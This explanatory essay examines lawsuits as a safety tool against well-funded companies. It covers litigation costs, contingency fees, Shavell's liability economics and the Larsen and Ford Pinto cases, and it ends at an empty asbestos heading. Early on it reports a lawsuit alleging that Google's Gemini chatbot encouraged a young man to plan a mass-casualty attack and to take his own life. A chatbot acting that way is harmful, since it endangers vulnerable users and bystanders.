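# Lawsuits as a tool for outspent technology safety advocates, and how far they reach AI

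## How a lawsuit lets a small party impose costs on a large one

Civil lawsuits are one way people try to make dangerous products safer. Someone injured by a product can sue its maker under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and seek money or a court order. Americans have brought such suits over cars, asbestos and cigarettes, and since 2024 families have brought them against companies that run AI chatbots. Lawsuits interest safety advocates because the companies they face can usually outspend them many times over on lobbying, and that advantage counts for less in court than in a legislature.

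Part of the reason is that a court, unlike a legislature, cannot simply ignore a weak group. Outsiders cannot force a legislative committee to schedule a bill, so an industry can often defeat one just by keeping it off the calendar. But once a plaintiff (the party who sues) has properly filed a complaint, the judge must rule on it and the defendant must respond, generally within 21 days in federal court, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's information service. If the defendant ignores the complaint, the clerk of the court "must enter" a default under the rule quoted by the Federal Judicial Center (2024), and a judgment without trial can follow. Even when their calendars are full, federal courts "cannot wholesale decline to hear cases", as *Pro Se Automation*, a study of people who sue without a lawyer, observes.

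Legislators can put off a bill, but a company that is sued has to respond. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, from March 2026, gives examples of both. A bipartisan coalition had pushed online child-safety bills for years and Congress was still debating them, while the White House was trying to kill a Utah bill on AI transparency and child safety. During the same period, a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life.

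A judge has to rule on the case, but not necessarily soon or in the plaintiff's favor. The plaintiff also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy, so a campaign group with a well-founded worry but no injured client will usually have its case dismissed.

### The stages of a suit

The cost of a suit depends mostly on how far it goes. *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (Hannaford-Agor and Waters, 2013) surveyed 312 experienced trial lawyers about the hours that each stage of a "typical" case takes. For professional malpractice, which relies on expert witnesses as a product case does, the median was 472 hours and about $122,000 per side if the case went through trial and its aftermath, compared with about $43,000 for a car accident. These are lawyers' estimates from 2012 for ordinary disputes in state courts, and a suit against a large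 manufacturer can cost far more.

Filing a lawsuit costs little compared with the rest of the case. Drafting the complaint and the other opening work took about 8 percent of the malpractice hours, or some 38 hours. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that the court also charges a fee, which it can waive for a plaintiff who cannot pay. Filing makes the accusation public and forces the company to hire lawyers and preserve its relevant records. AI tools have made this step even cheaper. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reported a count of 41,490 federal suits filed by people without lawyers in 2025, compared with an average of about 23,000 a year from 2005 to 2022. These plaintiffs still very rarely win, but Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, describes them as a costly new opponent for large law firms, so a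 plaintiff can evidently impose costs without a strong case.

The defendant's usual first move is a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case on the complaint alone. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. In federal court the facts must also make the claim plausible, a test that the U.S. Supreme Court set in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), an antitrust case, and later extended to civil suits generally. The plaintiff must allege enough facts to raise a reasonable expectation that the next stage will turn up evidence, which can be difficult when a product's design history is in the maker's files. The motion costs both sides little compared with what follows if the company loses and has to open those files.

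That next stage is discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testify under oath. The Court's majority in *Twombly* wanted a stricter test before a case gets that far, because the expense of discovery can "push cost-conscious defendants to settle even anemic cases". That expense gives the plaintiff leverage. An injured person may have a medical file and a phone to hand over, while a manufacturer has years of email and test reports. For *Where the Money Goes* (2012), Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of RAND, a research institute, obtained cost data on 57 cases from eight very large companies. Typically, about 73 percent of what the companies spent on producing electronic documents went on reviewing them, mainly by outside lawyers. These figures predate the wide use of software for document review.

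It is less clear how lopsided the burden is in an average case. In *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases*, Lee and Willging (2010) analysed costs reported by 828 plaintiffs' lawyers and 715 defence lawyers for federal cases that ended in late 2008. Plaintiffs who requested electronic records but did not produce any had costs about 37 percent higher than plaintiffs in cases without such requests. For defendants who produced electronic records but did not request any, the study found no statistically significant increase. The comparison controls for the complexity of the case and the number of disputes over electronic records, which may hide some of the burden, and it excludes costs that in-house lawyers reported. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that discovery always burdens the larger side more. A company is most likely to bear the heavier burden when its own files are the main evidence.

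After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no factual dispute requires a trial and the law clearly favours that side. Plaintiffs without a credible expert on what went wrong often lose at this stage, after paying for all the earlier ones. Lee and Willging found that any ruling on such a motion was associated with costs about 24 percent higher for plaintiffs and 22 percent higher for defendants. If the plaintiff's case survives, the company faces a jury.

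Trial is the most labour-intensive stage, taking between a third and a half of the lawyers' hours in the cases Hannaford-Agor and Waters examined. The plaintiff has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal case. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that only about 4 percent of the tort cases state courts closed in 2005 ended in a trial. Plaintiffs won about half of those trials, and half of the winners received $24,000 or less. Most of the trials were about car accidents, so these amounts are a poor guide to what a plaintiff might receive for a death or a lifelong disability.

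The loser can appeal, usually by arguing that the trial judge got the law wrong. An appeal can add years, during which a plaintiff with medical bills may become willing to accept less. It also matters more to a company that expects similar suits, because an appellate ruling on a point of law binds lower courts in later cases. Such a company has reason to settle the cases it might lose on appeal and keep fighting those where the facts favour it.

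The parties can settle at any of these points, even while the jury is deliberating. Ide (1994), presenting the American Bar Association's position in *The Role of the Justice System in the Product Liability Debate*, said that 90 to 95 percent of civil cases settle. That may be too high, since judges also dismiss many cases before trial. The terms and some of the evidence often stay private, so a company can pay partly for secrecy. A client may reasonably take the money even when an advocate wanted the documents made public.

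### What the plaintiff has to prove

Injury suits traditionally rest on negligence, meaning that the defendant caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. For a long time, people injured by a product they were using often could not sue on that ground. *The Tort Revolution* (Drake, 2010) describes a Missouri man who was killed in 1888 when a threshing machine broke apart. His widow lost in the state's supreme court because the machine's buyer was the farmer he was helping.

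Strict liability removed both obstacles, the need for a contract and the need to prove carelessness. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), the Supreme Court of California upheld a $65,000 verdict for William Greenman, who had been struck on the forehead by a piece of wood that flew out of a home power tool. The court said that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, and a defect in the product injures someone. The aim was to put the cost of such injuries on manufacturers instead of on people "powerless to protect themselves". Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote a similar rule into section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The rule applies even if the seller "has exercised all possible care", and most states adopted it.

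Drake credits this change to reform-minded judges and academics rather than safety campaigners, and finds no litigation campaign behind it of the kind that civil-rights lawyers ran. Manufacturers then took their complaints to legislatures, which can reverse court-made rules that favor plaintiffs, and a long fight over "tort reform" began.

The institute's later *Restatement (Third)* of 1998, whose text CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints, distinguishes three kinds of defect:

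- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as one badly made bolt in one truck. The maker is liable however careful it was.
- A design defect is a flaw in the plan that every unit shares. The plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

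Only the rule on manufacturing defects is fully strict. The other two use the words "foreseeable" and "reasonable", which bring back much of negligence. Courts in some states use different tests for design, such as what an ordinary consumer would expect. For an advocate, the design claim usually matters most, because a loss on design casts doubt on every unit the company has sold, while a loss over a badly made bolt involves only that bolt.

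### What a court can order

Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's losses, such as medical bills, lost wages and pain. They grow with the severity of the injury. In Ide's example, a 25-year-old carpenter who was earning $25,000 a year and can never work again has lost at least $1 million in wages alone.

Courts can add punitive damages to compensation to punish and deter. In tort cases, many state courts award them without a statute authorizing them, typically for malice or conscious disregard of safety, although U.S. Courts describes them as generally available only where a statute allows. They are rare. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, 5 percent of winning plaintiffs in 2005 state civil trials received them. They matter because discovery can uncover an internal memo showing that managers knew of a danger, which can turn an ordinary claim into one for punitive damages.

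An injunction orders the defendant to do something or stop doing it, so it comes closest to what a safety campaign wants. A civil penalty is a sum set by statute, often per violation, that normally goes to the government. Officials such as state attorneys general usually seek these penalties, though some environmental statutes let private citizens seek them through citizen suits.

### How a plaintiff without money pays for a case

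In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. In much of Europe, the loser pays at least part of the winner's costs, which makes it riskier to bring a doubtful claim against a rich opponent. American plaintiffs still have to fund the case from the start, usually through a contingency fee, where the lawyer takes a share of any recovery and nothing if the case fails. About one in three of the plaintiffs' lawyers in Lee and Willging's sample billed by the hour, compared with more than 95 percent of the defence lawyers.

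A hypothetical case shows why a firm would accept such terms. Suppose the brake controller on an electric scooter fails and the crash leaves a delivery rider, who earns $40,000 a year, unable to walk. A law firm agrees to cover all the costs, including its lawyers' time, in return for 40 percent of any recovery. It sees four ways the case could end.

| Outcome | Chance | Firm's costs | Recovery | Firm's fee |
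|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge dismisses early | 20% | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Settlement after discovery | 50% | $350,000 | $1,800,000 | $720,000 |
| Win at trial | 15% | $800,000 | $4,000,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Loss at trial | 15% | $800,000 | $0 | $0 |

On average, the firm collects $600,000 in fees and spends $425,000 on costs, for a profit of $175,000. The rider receives an average of $900,000 and risks nothing. Paying the costs directly would raise the rider's average to $1,075,000, but the rider would have to find up to $800,000, twenty years' pay, and accept a 15 percent chance of losing all of it. The firm can take that risk because it has other cases. One such case has a 35 percent chance of bringing in no fee, but the chance that ten unrelated ones all bring in nothing is about 1 in 36,000.

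After discovery, the company settles because a trial would cost it more. The rider has an even chance of winning $4 million, so the company expects to pay $2 million on average, plus, say, $1 million for its own defence. Any settlement below $3 million saves it money. The rider's law firm has an even stronger reason to settle, because it would receive $720,000 at once, while a trial would bring an average fee of $800,000 less another $450,000 in costs. The rider gives up a gamble worth $1.2 million on average for a certain $1,080,000. On these figures, no one gains financially by holding out for a recall or for publication of the company's test reports.

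If the injury were a broken wrist and the recoveries were a tenth as large, but the costs stayed the same, the expected fee would fall to $60,000 and no sensible firm would take the case, however defective the brake. Ide conceded that lawyers cannot afford to take "even many legitimate" cases. Lawyers who work for contingency fees therefore favor cases with grave injuries and defendants who can pay. Contingency fees also don't help a plaintiff who wants only an injunction, since there is no money to share. For some such cases, legislatures have passed fee-shifting statutes, which let a winning plaintiff recover reasonable lawyers' fees from the defendant and are common in civil-rights and environmental law.

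Pooling makes small claims worth pursuing. Five hundred riders with broken wrists would bring in $30 million in expected fees, enough to pay for a thorough investigation of the brake. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds all who do not opt out. The judge must first find that the members' claims have enough in common. Judges often find this for overcharged customers but not for people with physical injuries, because their medical histories and use of the product differ.

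Injury suits more often remain separate claims that are coordinated before trial. In federal multidistrict litigation, a panel of judges sends similar suits from around the country to a single judge for pretrial proceedings. Some states, including California, have their own version. The plaintiffs' lawyers share documents, depositions and much of the expert work.

The judge may then hold bellwether trials, which are early trials of a few cases that help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. The verdict in each formally binds only the parties to that case. But if 2,000 others are waiting and a verdict raises the expected value of each by $50,000, the company's expected liability grows by $100 million. Plaintiffs also risk losing every case at once. The 1-in-36,000 figure assumed unrelated cases, but a single ruling that the law does not recognise the plaintiffs' common claim can end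 all 2,000.

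## What economic theory predicts about lawsuits and safety

People who sue over an injury usually want compensation, but safety advocates also want the company to make its next product safer. Economists have a simple model of when the prospect of paying damages will lead a company to do that.

In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, the economist Steven Shavell (2005) describes an injurer who compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it would avoid. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the total harm from the accidents it would prevent. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will take such precautions out of self-interest, because the damages it avoids equal the harm it prevents.

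Suppose the company that sold the faulty scooter brake is planning a new model and expects to sell 100,000. A better brake controller would add $20 per scooter, or $2 million in all. The company expects 12 serious crashes with the old controller and two with the better one, each causing $500,000 of harm. Spending the $2 million would prevent $5 million of harm. If every victim wins full compensation, the better controller also saves the company $3 million after its added cost.

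In practice, some victims never sue, because they don't know what caused the crash or can't afford to find out, and some who sue lose. If only 30 percent recover damages, the better brake costs the company $2 million but saves it only $1.5 million in damages, so it keeps the old brake and ten more people crash. The company switches only if more than 40 percent of victims recover damages.

Courts could restore the incentive by raising the damages of victims who recover. If p is the fraction of victims who sue successfully and d is the damages each of them receives, the company expects to pay p times d for each accident. This equals the harm h when d is h/p, so courts would have to multiply ordinary damages by 1/p. With p at 30 percent, each successful plaintiff would receive about $1.67 million, and three such plaintiffs out of ten victims would cost the company the full $5 million.

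Shavell recommends the multiplier only where injurers are likely to escape suit, so a firm that dumps toxic waste at night should pay extra, but one that causes harm in plain view should not. If all ten crash victims sued and each received $1.67 million, the company would be willing to spend up to $16.7 million to prevent $5 million of harm. Judges and juries generally base punitive damages on how badly the defendant behaved, not on its chance of escaping suit.

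A company's own legal bills offset part of the shortfall, because it pays them even when it wins. Suppose five of the ten victims sue, three of them win, and each suit costs the company $150,000 to defend. Keeping the old brake now costs $2.25 million ($1.5 million in damages and $750,000 in legal fees), so the $2 million part is cheaper. Legal fees favor the better brake only because it would have prevented those suits. If a company expects people to sue however careful it is, being more careful saves it nothing on legal fees.

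The kind of liability also affects how much a company sells. Under negligence, the company still has reason to fit the better brake, because taking reasonable care frees it from liability. But two riders will crash even with that brake, at a cost of $1 million, or $10 per scooter. Under strict liability, the company pays that cost and adds it to the price, so it sells fewer scooters. The price stays too low under negligence because the riders bear the cost instead. Design claims resemble negligence claims, so they give a company little reason to sell less of a product that remains dangerous even when well designed.

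Victims also decide whether to sue without considering what the suit does for safety. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident is certain to cause $100 of harm unless the injurer spends $1 on a precaution, which cuts the chance to 1 percent. A suit costs the victim $200, so nobody sues, the injurer spends nothing, and the harm happens every time. If injurers knew that victims would sue despite the expense, the expected total cost would fall from $100 to $4. No single victim has a reason to make that threat credible, but an advocacy group that pays for suits might. Victims can also sue when suits add little to safety. Car accidents account for about half of American tort litigation, and Shavell suspects that much of the expense is wasted, because fear of being hurt already gives drivers a reason to be careful.

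### When regulation works better

A government can also order companies to take a precaution. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that decide whether lawsuits or regulation work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each method costs to run.

A regulator has to work out which precautions are worth their cost, which the company often knows better. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm, and the company can choose its own precautions. If an agency understands a hazard better than the companies do, a rule makes more sense. Liability loses some of its advantage in design-defect cases, because the court has to judge the design as well as the harm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*,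 add that when courts make mistakes, companies cannot predict what they will owe and may abandon useful products. They propose that regulators set standards in advance and that compliance reduce or remove liability.

Companies can escape liability when victims do not know who hurt them or cannot prove it. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose pollution from a factory raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 140. Each patient can show only a 29 percent chance that the factory was responsible, so all 140 lose, even though the factory caused 40 of the cancers. The probability of liability, p, is then zero, so multiplying damages does not help. A court could instead make the factory pay each patient 29 percent of that patient's losses, which adds up to full damages for 40 cancers. Shavell's survey notes that courts have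 sometimes used this proportional approach.

Lawsuits can cost less to run than regulation because nobody spends anything on them until someone is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect safe companies as well as dangerous ones. But once someone is hurt, lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. If a factory's smoke slightly harms a million people, measuring each person's loss in court could cost more than regulating the factory.

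In Shavell's 1983 working paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, these factors favor liability for ordinary accidents and direct regulation for serious hazards to health or the environment. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), also by Shavell, shows that neither method is always better and that using both is generally best. This comparison assumes that the government is able to choose between them. When advocates cannot get a bill onto the calendar, the alternative to a lawsuit is often no regulation at all.

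### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. For example, a small company with $5 million in assets might store explosive chemicals, with a 1 percent chance each year of a blast that would do $200 million of harm. A safety system costing $300,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.2 percent, which reduces the expected harm by $1.6 million a year. But the company can never lose more than its $5 million, so the system would save it only 0.8 percent of that, or $40,000 a year, and the company does not buy it.

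Raising the damages to $400 million would change nothing, because the company could not pay the first $200 million. The 1/p multiplier therefore fails when the harm is largest relative to the company's assets. However, a company may have enough at stake to buy the system even if it could not pay the full damages. Under strict liability, this company would buy it with about $37.5 million in assets. Under negligence, $30 million would be enough if buying the system counts as reasonable care and removes all liability. If the system cost $1.5 million a year, still slightly less than the harm it prevents, the company would need $187.5 million in assets under strict liability.

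Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem, because full cover would cost this company at least $2 million a year, while going without costs it an average of $50,000. If the law makes insurance compulsory, the outcome depends on whether the insurer can check for the safety system. If it can, it can charge $1.6 million less to a company that has the system, so spending $300,000 on the system saves the company money. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and the company has no financial reason to be careful.

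Shavell's survey lists several other remedies. The state can tax the company each year on the expected harm. The company is more likely to be able to afford this tax than damages for the harm itself. The state can also require a minimum level of assets, regulate the activity directly or prosecute the people responsible. Courts can hold a larger business liable if it has some control over the smaller one, such as a contractor that hires a subcontractor or a lender that could withhold funds. Similar ideas appear in proposals on catastrophic AI risk, where the harm could exceed the assets of even the largest companies.

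### Companies that are sued again and again

So far the model has treated each suit separately. In *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, the legal scholar Marc Galanter (1974) divides the parties to lawsuits into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who go often. An injured rider is usually a one-shotter and a large manufacturer is a repeat player. The rider wants the best result in one case, while the manufacturer can accept losing some cases if that gets it better legal rules for the rest.

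Suppose a rider's case against a company is on appeal, and the rider has a 60 percent chance of winning $1 million. Continuing the case is worth $600,000 to the rider. A win would also set a precedent that adds $50,000 to the value of each of 2,000 other claims, or $100 million in total, so the company expects to lose $60.6 million if it lets the court decide. It offers the rider $2 million, the rider accepts, and the court never rules. When the company will probably win an appeal, it refuses to settle, even if settling would cost less than paying its lawyers. Over time, the courts make their rules mostly in cases that the company chose to fight.

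Repeat players have other advantages. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (Grossman, Kritzer and Macaulay, 1999) gives the example of a manufacturer that expects people to challenge a particular part. The manufacturer pays for research to defend the part, then refines its legal strategy from one case to the next. It may also get to know judges and court clerks.

Some evidence suggests that stronger parties win more. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* reviews studies in which governments did better than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. But Lempert, in *A Classic at 25*, was unconvinced after 25 years of this research that the "haves" come out ahead in litigation, or that being a repeat player matters much. Win rates are also a poor test of Galanter's theory. If companies settle the cases they would lose, they will win most of the rest, even if they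 have paid everyone with a strong claim well.

Galanter asked whether the "have-nots" could obtain reform by acting together, and several arrangements help them do that. A law firm that handles hundreds of similar injury cases is a repeat player, and multidistrict litigation lets many such firms share documents and experts. State attorneys general and advocacy groups may want a court order or a precedent more than money, so they could turn down the $2 million.

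A contingency fee on its own does not have this effect. It pays for the case, but the client decides whether to settle, and neither client nor lawyer earns anything from a ruling that helps 2,000 strangers. Class actions help more with cost than with precedent, because a company can still avoid a ruling by settling with the whole class if the judge approves. Bellwether verdicts set no precedent either, and a company can settle its most dangerous bellwether cases before a jury hears them.

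### Whether product liability adds anything

Lawsuits do not improve safety if the company would have taken the precaution anyway. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, a much-debated 2010 article by Polinsky and Shavell, argues that this is often true of widely sold products. Customers avoid a product with a reputation for hurting people, and journalists and regulators pay most attention to products with millions of users. Liability should be credited only with the safety it adds beyond what these pressures already produce. The few available studies, of light aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, found no measurable gain.

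*A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) weighs that small benefit against a large cost. For every dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses, which the paper compares to a cash machine that charges $100 to withdraw $100. These expenses also raise prices. In the paper's example, a widget costs $10 to make and causes an average of $1 of harm, so anyone who values it at more than $11 should have one. If the maker and the buyer each expect 40 cents of legal costs, the effective price is $11.80, and someone who values the widget at $11.50 won't buy it.

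They accept that liability can help when customers and regulators both miss a danger. Buyers may not realize that a shield on a lawnmower would stop the mower from throwing stones, and regulators may not require a shield. The threat of a suit could then lead the manufacturer to add one, although a court might also fail to see its value.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, object that this holds lawsuits to a much harder test than markets or regulators. Few studies examine whether liability makes products safer, and those that exist use rough data, so the lack of a clear effect proves little. Polinsky and Shavell support their confidence in markets with only a handful of products that lost sales after bad publicity. Customers can also learn of a defect too late, as with Firestone tires, which probably killed several hundred people before the recall.

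Their other main objection is that the three pressures are not separate. Reporters and regulators sometimes learn of a danger because someone sued, so without lawsuits, market and regulatory pressure would also be weaker. And if liability and regulation do duplicate each other, that is no more a reason to drop liability than to drop regulation, since whichever pressure one considers second will tend to look unnecessary. Kahn (1994), in *Regulation and Simple Arithmetic*, had already made the opposite argument to Polinsky and Shavell's. Kahn held that companies' precautions against liability often match or exceed what regulators require, and that damages are usually much larger than regulators' penalties, so regulation imposes little additional cost.

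In their reply, Polinsky and Shavell deny proposing to end liability for all widely sold products. They also point out that Goldberg and Zipursky cite no study in which product liability reduced accidents, and that they call the case for liability easy without discussing its costs. Both complaints are fair. But Goldberg and Zipursky do not think that costs and benefits settle the matter. They believe someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker accountable, however much or little liability adds to safety. On safety itself, the two sides disagree mainly about how much liability adds and who has to prove it. Goldberg and Zipursky have the stronger position on the evidence, because weak studies that find no effect do not establish that there is none. Polinsky and Shavell's point about cost is strong, but it concerns whether product liability's benefits to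 society justify its costs, and a campaigner may care more about whether a suit makes the product safer at all.

### Bystanders and missing regulators

Polinsky and Shavell's argument depends on customers and regulators putting pressure on the company. If the people at risk are not customers, much of that pressure disappears. A pizzeria that gives its customers food poisoning will lose business, but one whose drivers hit pedestrians probably won't. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to $23.6 billion in the next quarter. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers to the company.

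Polinsky and Shavell also concede that product liability would "undoubtedly" add more to safety if there were no regulation. But they think liability should be judged against a background of better regulation, which might leave lawsuits even less to add. That is reasonable for someone designing a legal system from scratch, but it matters less to advocates whose opponents have blocked better regulation. If there is no regulator and bystanders bear the harm, Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning implies that liability may be a company's main financial reason to be careful.

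Customers are not always well protected either. According to Shavell's survey, if buyers cannot tell which company's product is safer, no company can charge more for safety, so without liability none pays for it. The suit over Google's Gemini chatbot involves risks to both users and bystanders. The son who died used Gemini, but the people he allegedly planned to attack might never have used it.

Liability still faces obstacles even where the case for it is stronger. Bystanders may be harder to identify than customers and may find it harder to prove what hurt them, which lowers p. Accidents that injure many bystanders are also the most likely to cause more damage than the company can pay for.

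### What the models leave open

Economic models show what follows from stated conditions, but the numbers have to come from elsewhere. Given p, a model shows how large damages must be to restore the incentive, and that no increase in damages will influence a company that has already run out of money. The scooter company fits the better brake if 41 percent of victims recover damages but not if 39 percent do, and possibly nobody at the company knows which figure is closer to the truth.

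The models also treat a company as a single person who adds up costs correctly. In a real company, the engineer who chooses the brake may never hear about the claims, and the manager who approved it may have left before the first suit. The models also leave out what happens outside the case, such as a regulator reading a disclosed memo or a legislature changing the law to protect the industry. Any of these could affect safety more than the damages do, for better or worse, so estimating the size of the effect requires evidence about what companies did after people sued them.

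## Case histories of suits over cars and asbestos

The fullest accounts of what companies did after being sued come from suits over single products. The records of suits over cars and asbestos are long and detailed enough to trace who found the danger, what the suits cost and when the product changed.

### Injuries that a car's design makes worse

Well before the late 1960s, drivers could sue over a defect that caused a crash. According to Philo, a trial lawyer writing in that decade, General Motors (GM) faced more than 150 suits over the 1961 Pontiac Tempest, which had a part under the front end that caught on railroad tracks and manhole covers. GM redesigned the car within about a year. But if a car's design had only made the injuries worse, carmakers could mount a strong defense by arguing that the crash was someone else's fault.

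Erling Larsen's case weakened that defense. In 1964 Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering shaft back into his head. The shaft was solid and began just ahead of the front tires, so a blow to the car's left front corner went straight toward the driver. GM argued that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safe in a collision, because cars are not meant for collisions. The trial judge agreed and ended the case without a trial. In a different case, a federal appeals court had accepted the same argument in 1966 and said any such duty should come from the legislature.

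Judge Floyd Gibson's opinion in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968) reversed that ruling. Gibson reasoned that nobody can drive without some risk of collision, and cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of cars are at some point in a crash that injures or kills someone. A manufacturer must therefore take reasonable care to limit injuries in a crash. It does not have to build a crash-proof car, and it is liable only for the harm that its design adds. If a driver would have broken an arm in any car but also suffers a brain injury because of the steering shaft, the manufacturer is liable only for the brain injury.

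GM also argued that Congress had taken over the subject with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. But under the act, a company that meets a federal standard can still be liable under judge-made common law. Larsen won only the right to go on with his suit, but Florida's supreme court adopted the ruling's reasoning in 1976, and later judges credited *Larsen* with founding the "crashworthiness" doctrine. Writing as a GM lawyer, Babcock (1994) said in *Approaches to Product Liability Risk in the U.S. Automotive Industry* that any collision could now lead to a product liability suit.

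### The Ford Pinto

The best-known suit of this kind concerned the Pinto, a small car that Ford planned to sell for no more than $2,000. Judge Tamura's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) describes a rushed project in which styling came before engineering. Because of the styling, the fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches to absorb an impact. A rear-end crash could push the tank forward onto exposed bolts. In Ford's own tests, an impact at 21 miles per hour punctured the tank.

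In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a car traveling at 28 to 37 miles per hour hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire and Gray died of her burns. Her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body. Grimshaw and Gray's family sued Ford, and the trial lasted six months. Their main witness on the design was Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-test program. Copp testified that senior managers knew the fuel tank was vulnerable and could be fixed cheaply, but went ahead with the design to save money. Four changes costing $15.30 per car would have kept the tank safe in a crash like Gray's.

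Federal regulators had proposed requiring cars, starting in 1972, to survive a 20-mile-per-hour rear impact without a significant fuel leak. The Pinto could not have met this standard, which did not apply until the 1977 models. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) blamed the delay on eight years of resistance by Ford. A company that did break a federal safety standard could be fined at most $800,000 for a related series of violations.

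In February 1978 the jury awarded about $2.5 million in compensation to Grimshaw and $560,000 to Gray's family. It also awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge found the punitive award excessive, largely because it so far exceeded the compensation, and gave Grimshaw a choice between $3.5 million and a new trial. Gray's family could not seek punitive damages because California did not allow them in wrongful-death suits. The appeals court upheld the $3.5 million, and Tamura wrote that punitive damages had to be large because fines were too small to deter a mass manufacturer. Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages* dates the denial of a further hearing to September 1981, more than nine years after the crash.

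The reduced award was about 0.36 percent of Ford's 1976 profit. (The opinion gives 0.03 percent, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Including compensation, Ford owed about $6.6 million before interest. Making the four changes at the factory to the 1.4 million cars that Ford later recalled would have cost about $21 million. Grimshaw's case alone therefore cost Ford less than the safer design would have, although the jury's original award would have cost it more. But Ford also faced more than a hundred other suits over rear-end crashes, and Mother Jones reported that it had already paid millions to settle some of them privately.

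Ford altered new Pintos for the 1977 model year to meet the federal rule, before the Grimshaw verdict. In June 1978, four months after the verdict, it agreed to recall older Pintos and fit them with a longer filler pipe, a better cap seal and a plastic shield for the tank. The verdict may not explain the recall, because Ford faced other pressures too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, had begun investigating in 1977 and had made an initial finding of a defect in May 1978. A critical television report was also about to air.

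The suits did help start that investigation. Danley (2005), in *Polishing up the Pinto*, notes that the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, had petitioned NHTSA in the mid-1970s using information from lawyers preparing cases against Ford. The center says it gave the same material to Mother Jones. So litigation probably contributed more through the evidence lawyers gathered than through the $125 million award, and much of that contribution came before the verdict.

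### The dispute over Ford's memo

Many people remember the Pinto for a memo in which Ford supposedly compared the cost of fixing the car with the cost of paying burn victims, and chose not to fix it. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the figures. Preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires was valued at $49.5 million, with each death counted at $200,000. Adding an $11 part to each of 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million.

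The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, as its heading shows, not rear-end crashes. It covered far more vehicles than the roughly half million Pintos Ford built in a year. The $200,000 was based on NHTSA's estimate of what a death costs society, not on what Ford expected to pay in court. Ford wrote the memo to oppose a proposed regulation, after the Pinto was already on sale, so it cannot explain the original design.

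Schwartz's correction does not clear Ford of ignoring its crash tests. The appeals court based that finding on Copp's testimony and on other documents, including a 1971 report on how much Ford would save by deferring fixes to its fuel systems.

Schwartz also questioned whether the Pinto was unusually dangerous. Mother Jones had estimated at least 500 burn deaths, while NHTSA's investigators found 27 in rear-end fires. Danley, citing Schwartz, reports that the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars a year, slightly fewer than the 7.3 for small cars generally. A Ford analysis of rear-end fires from 1975 to 1980 put the Pinto's fatality rate at 2.74, compared with 2.24 for other small cars. The second comparison is closer to what the plaintiffs alleged, but it is rough because it includes Volkswagen Beetles, which had no fuel tank at the back, and later Pintos that Ford had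 already improved. The Pinto was probably about as safe as its rivals overall, but somewhat worse in one rare kind of crash.

A jury that hears about one burned child does not see that comparison. Babcock also complained that verdicts give engineers no usable rule. One jury may fault a fuel tank for not being on the left side, another for not being on the right, and a third may find nothing wrong with where it is. Juries don't explain their reasons, and their verdicts come years after the design work. Babcock concluded that federal standards influence designers much more. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Pinto's 1977 changes fit his view.

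### Asbestos

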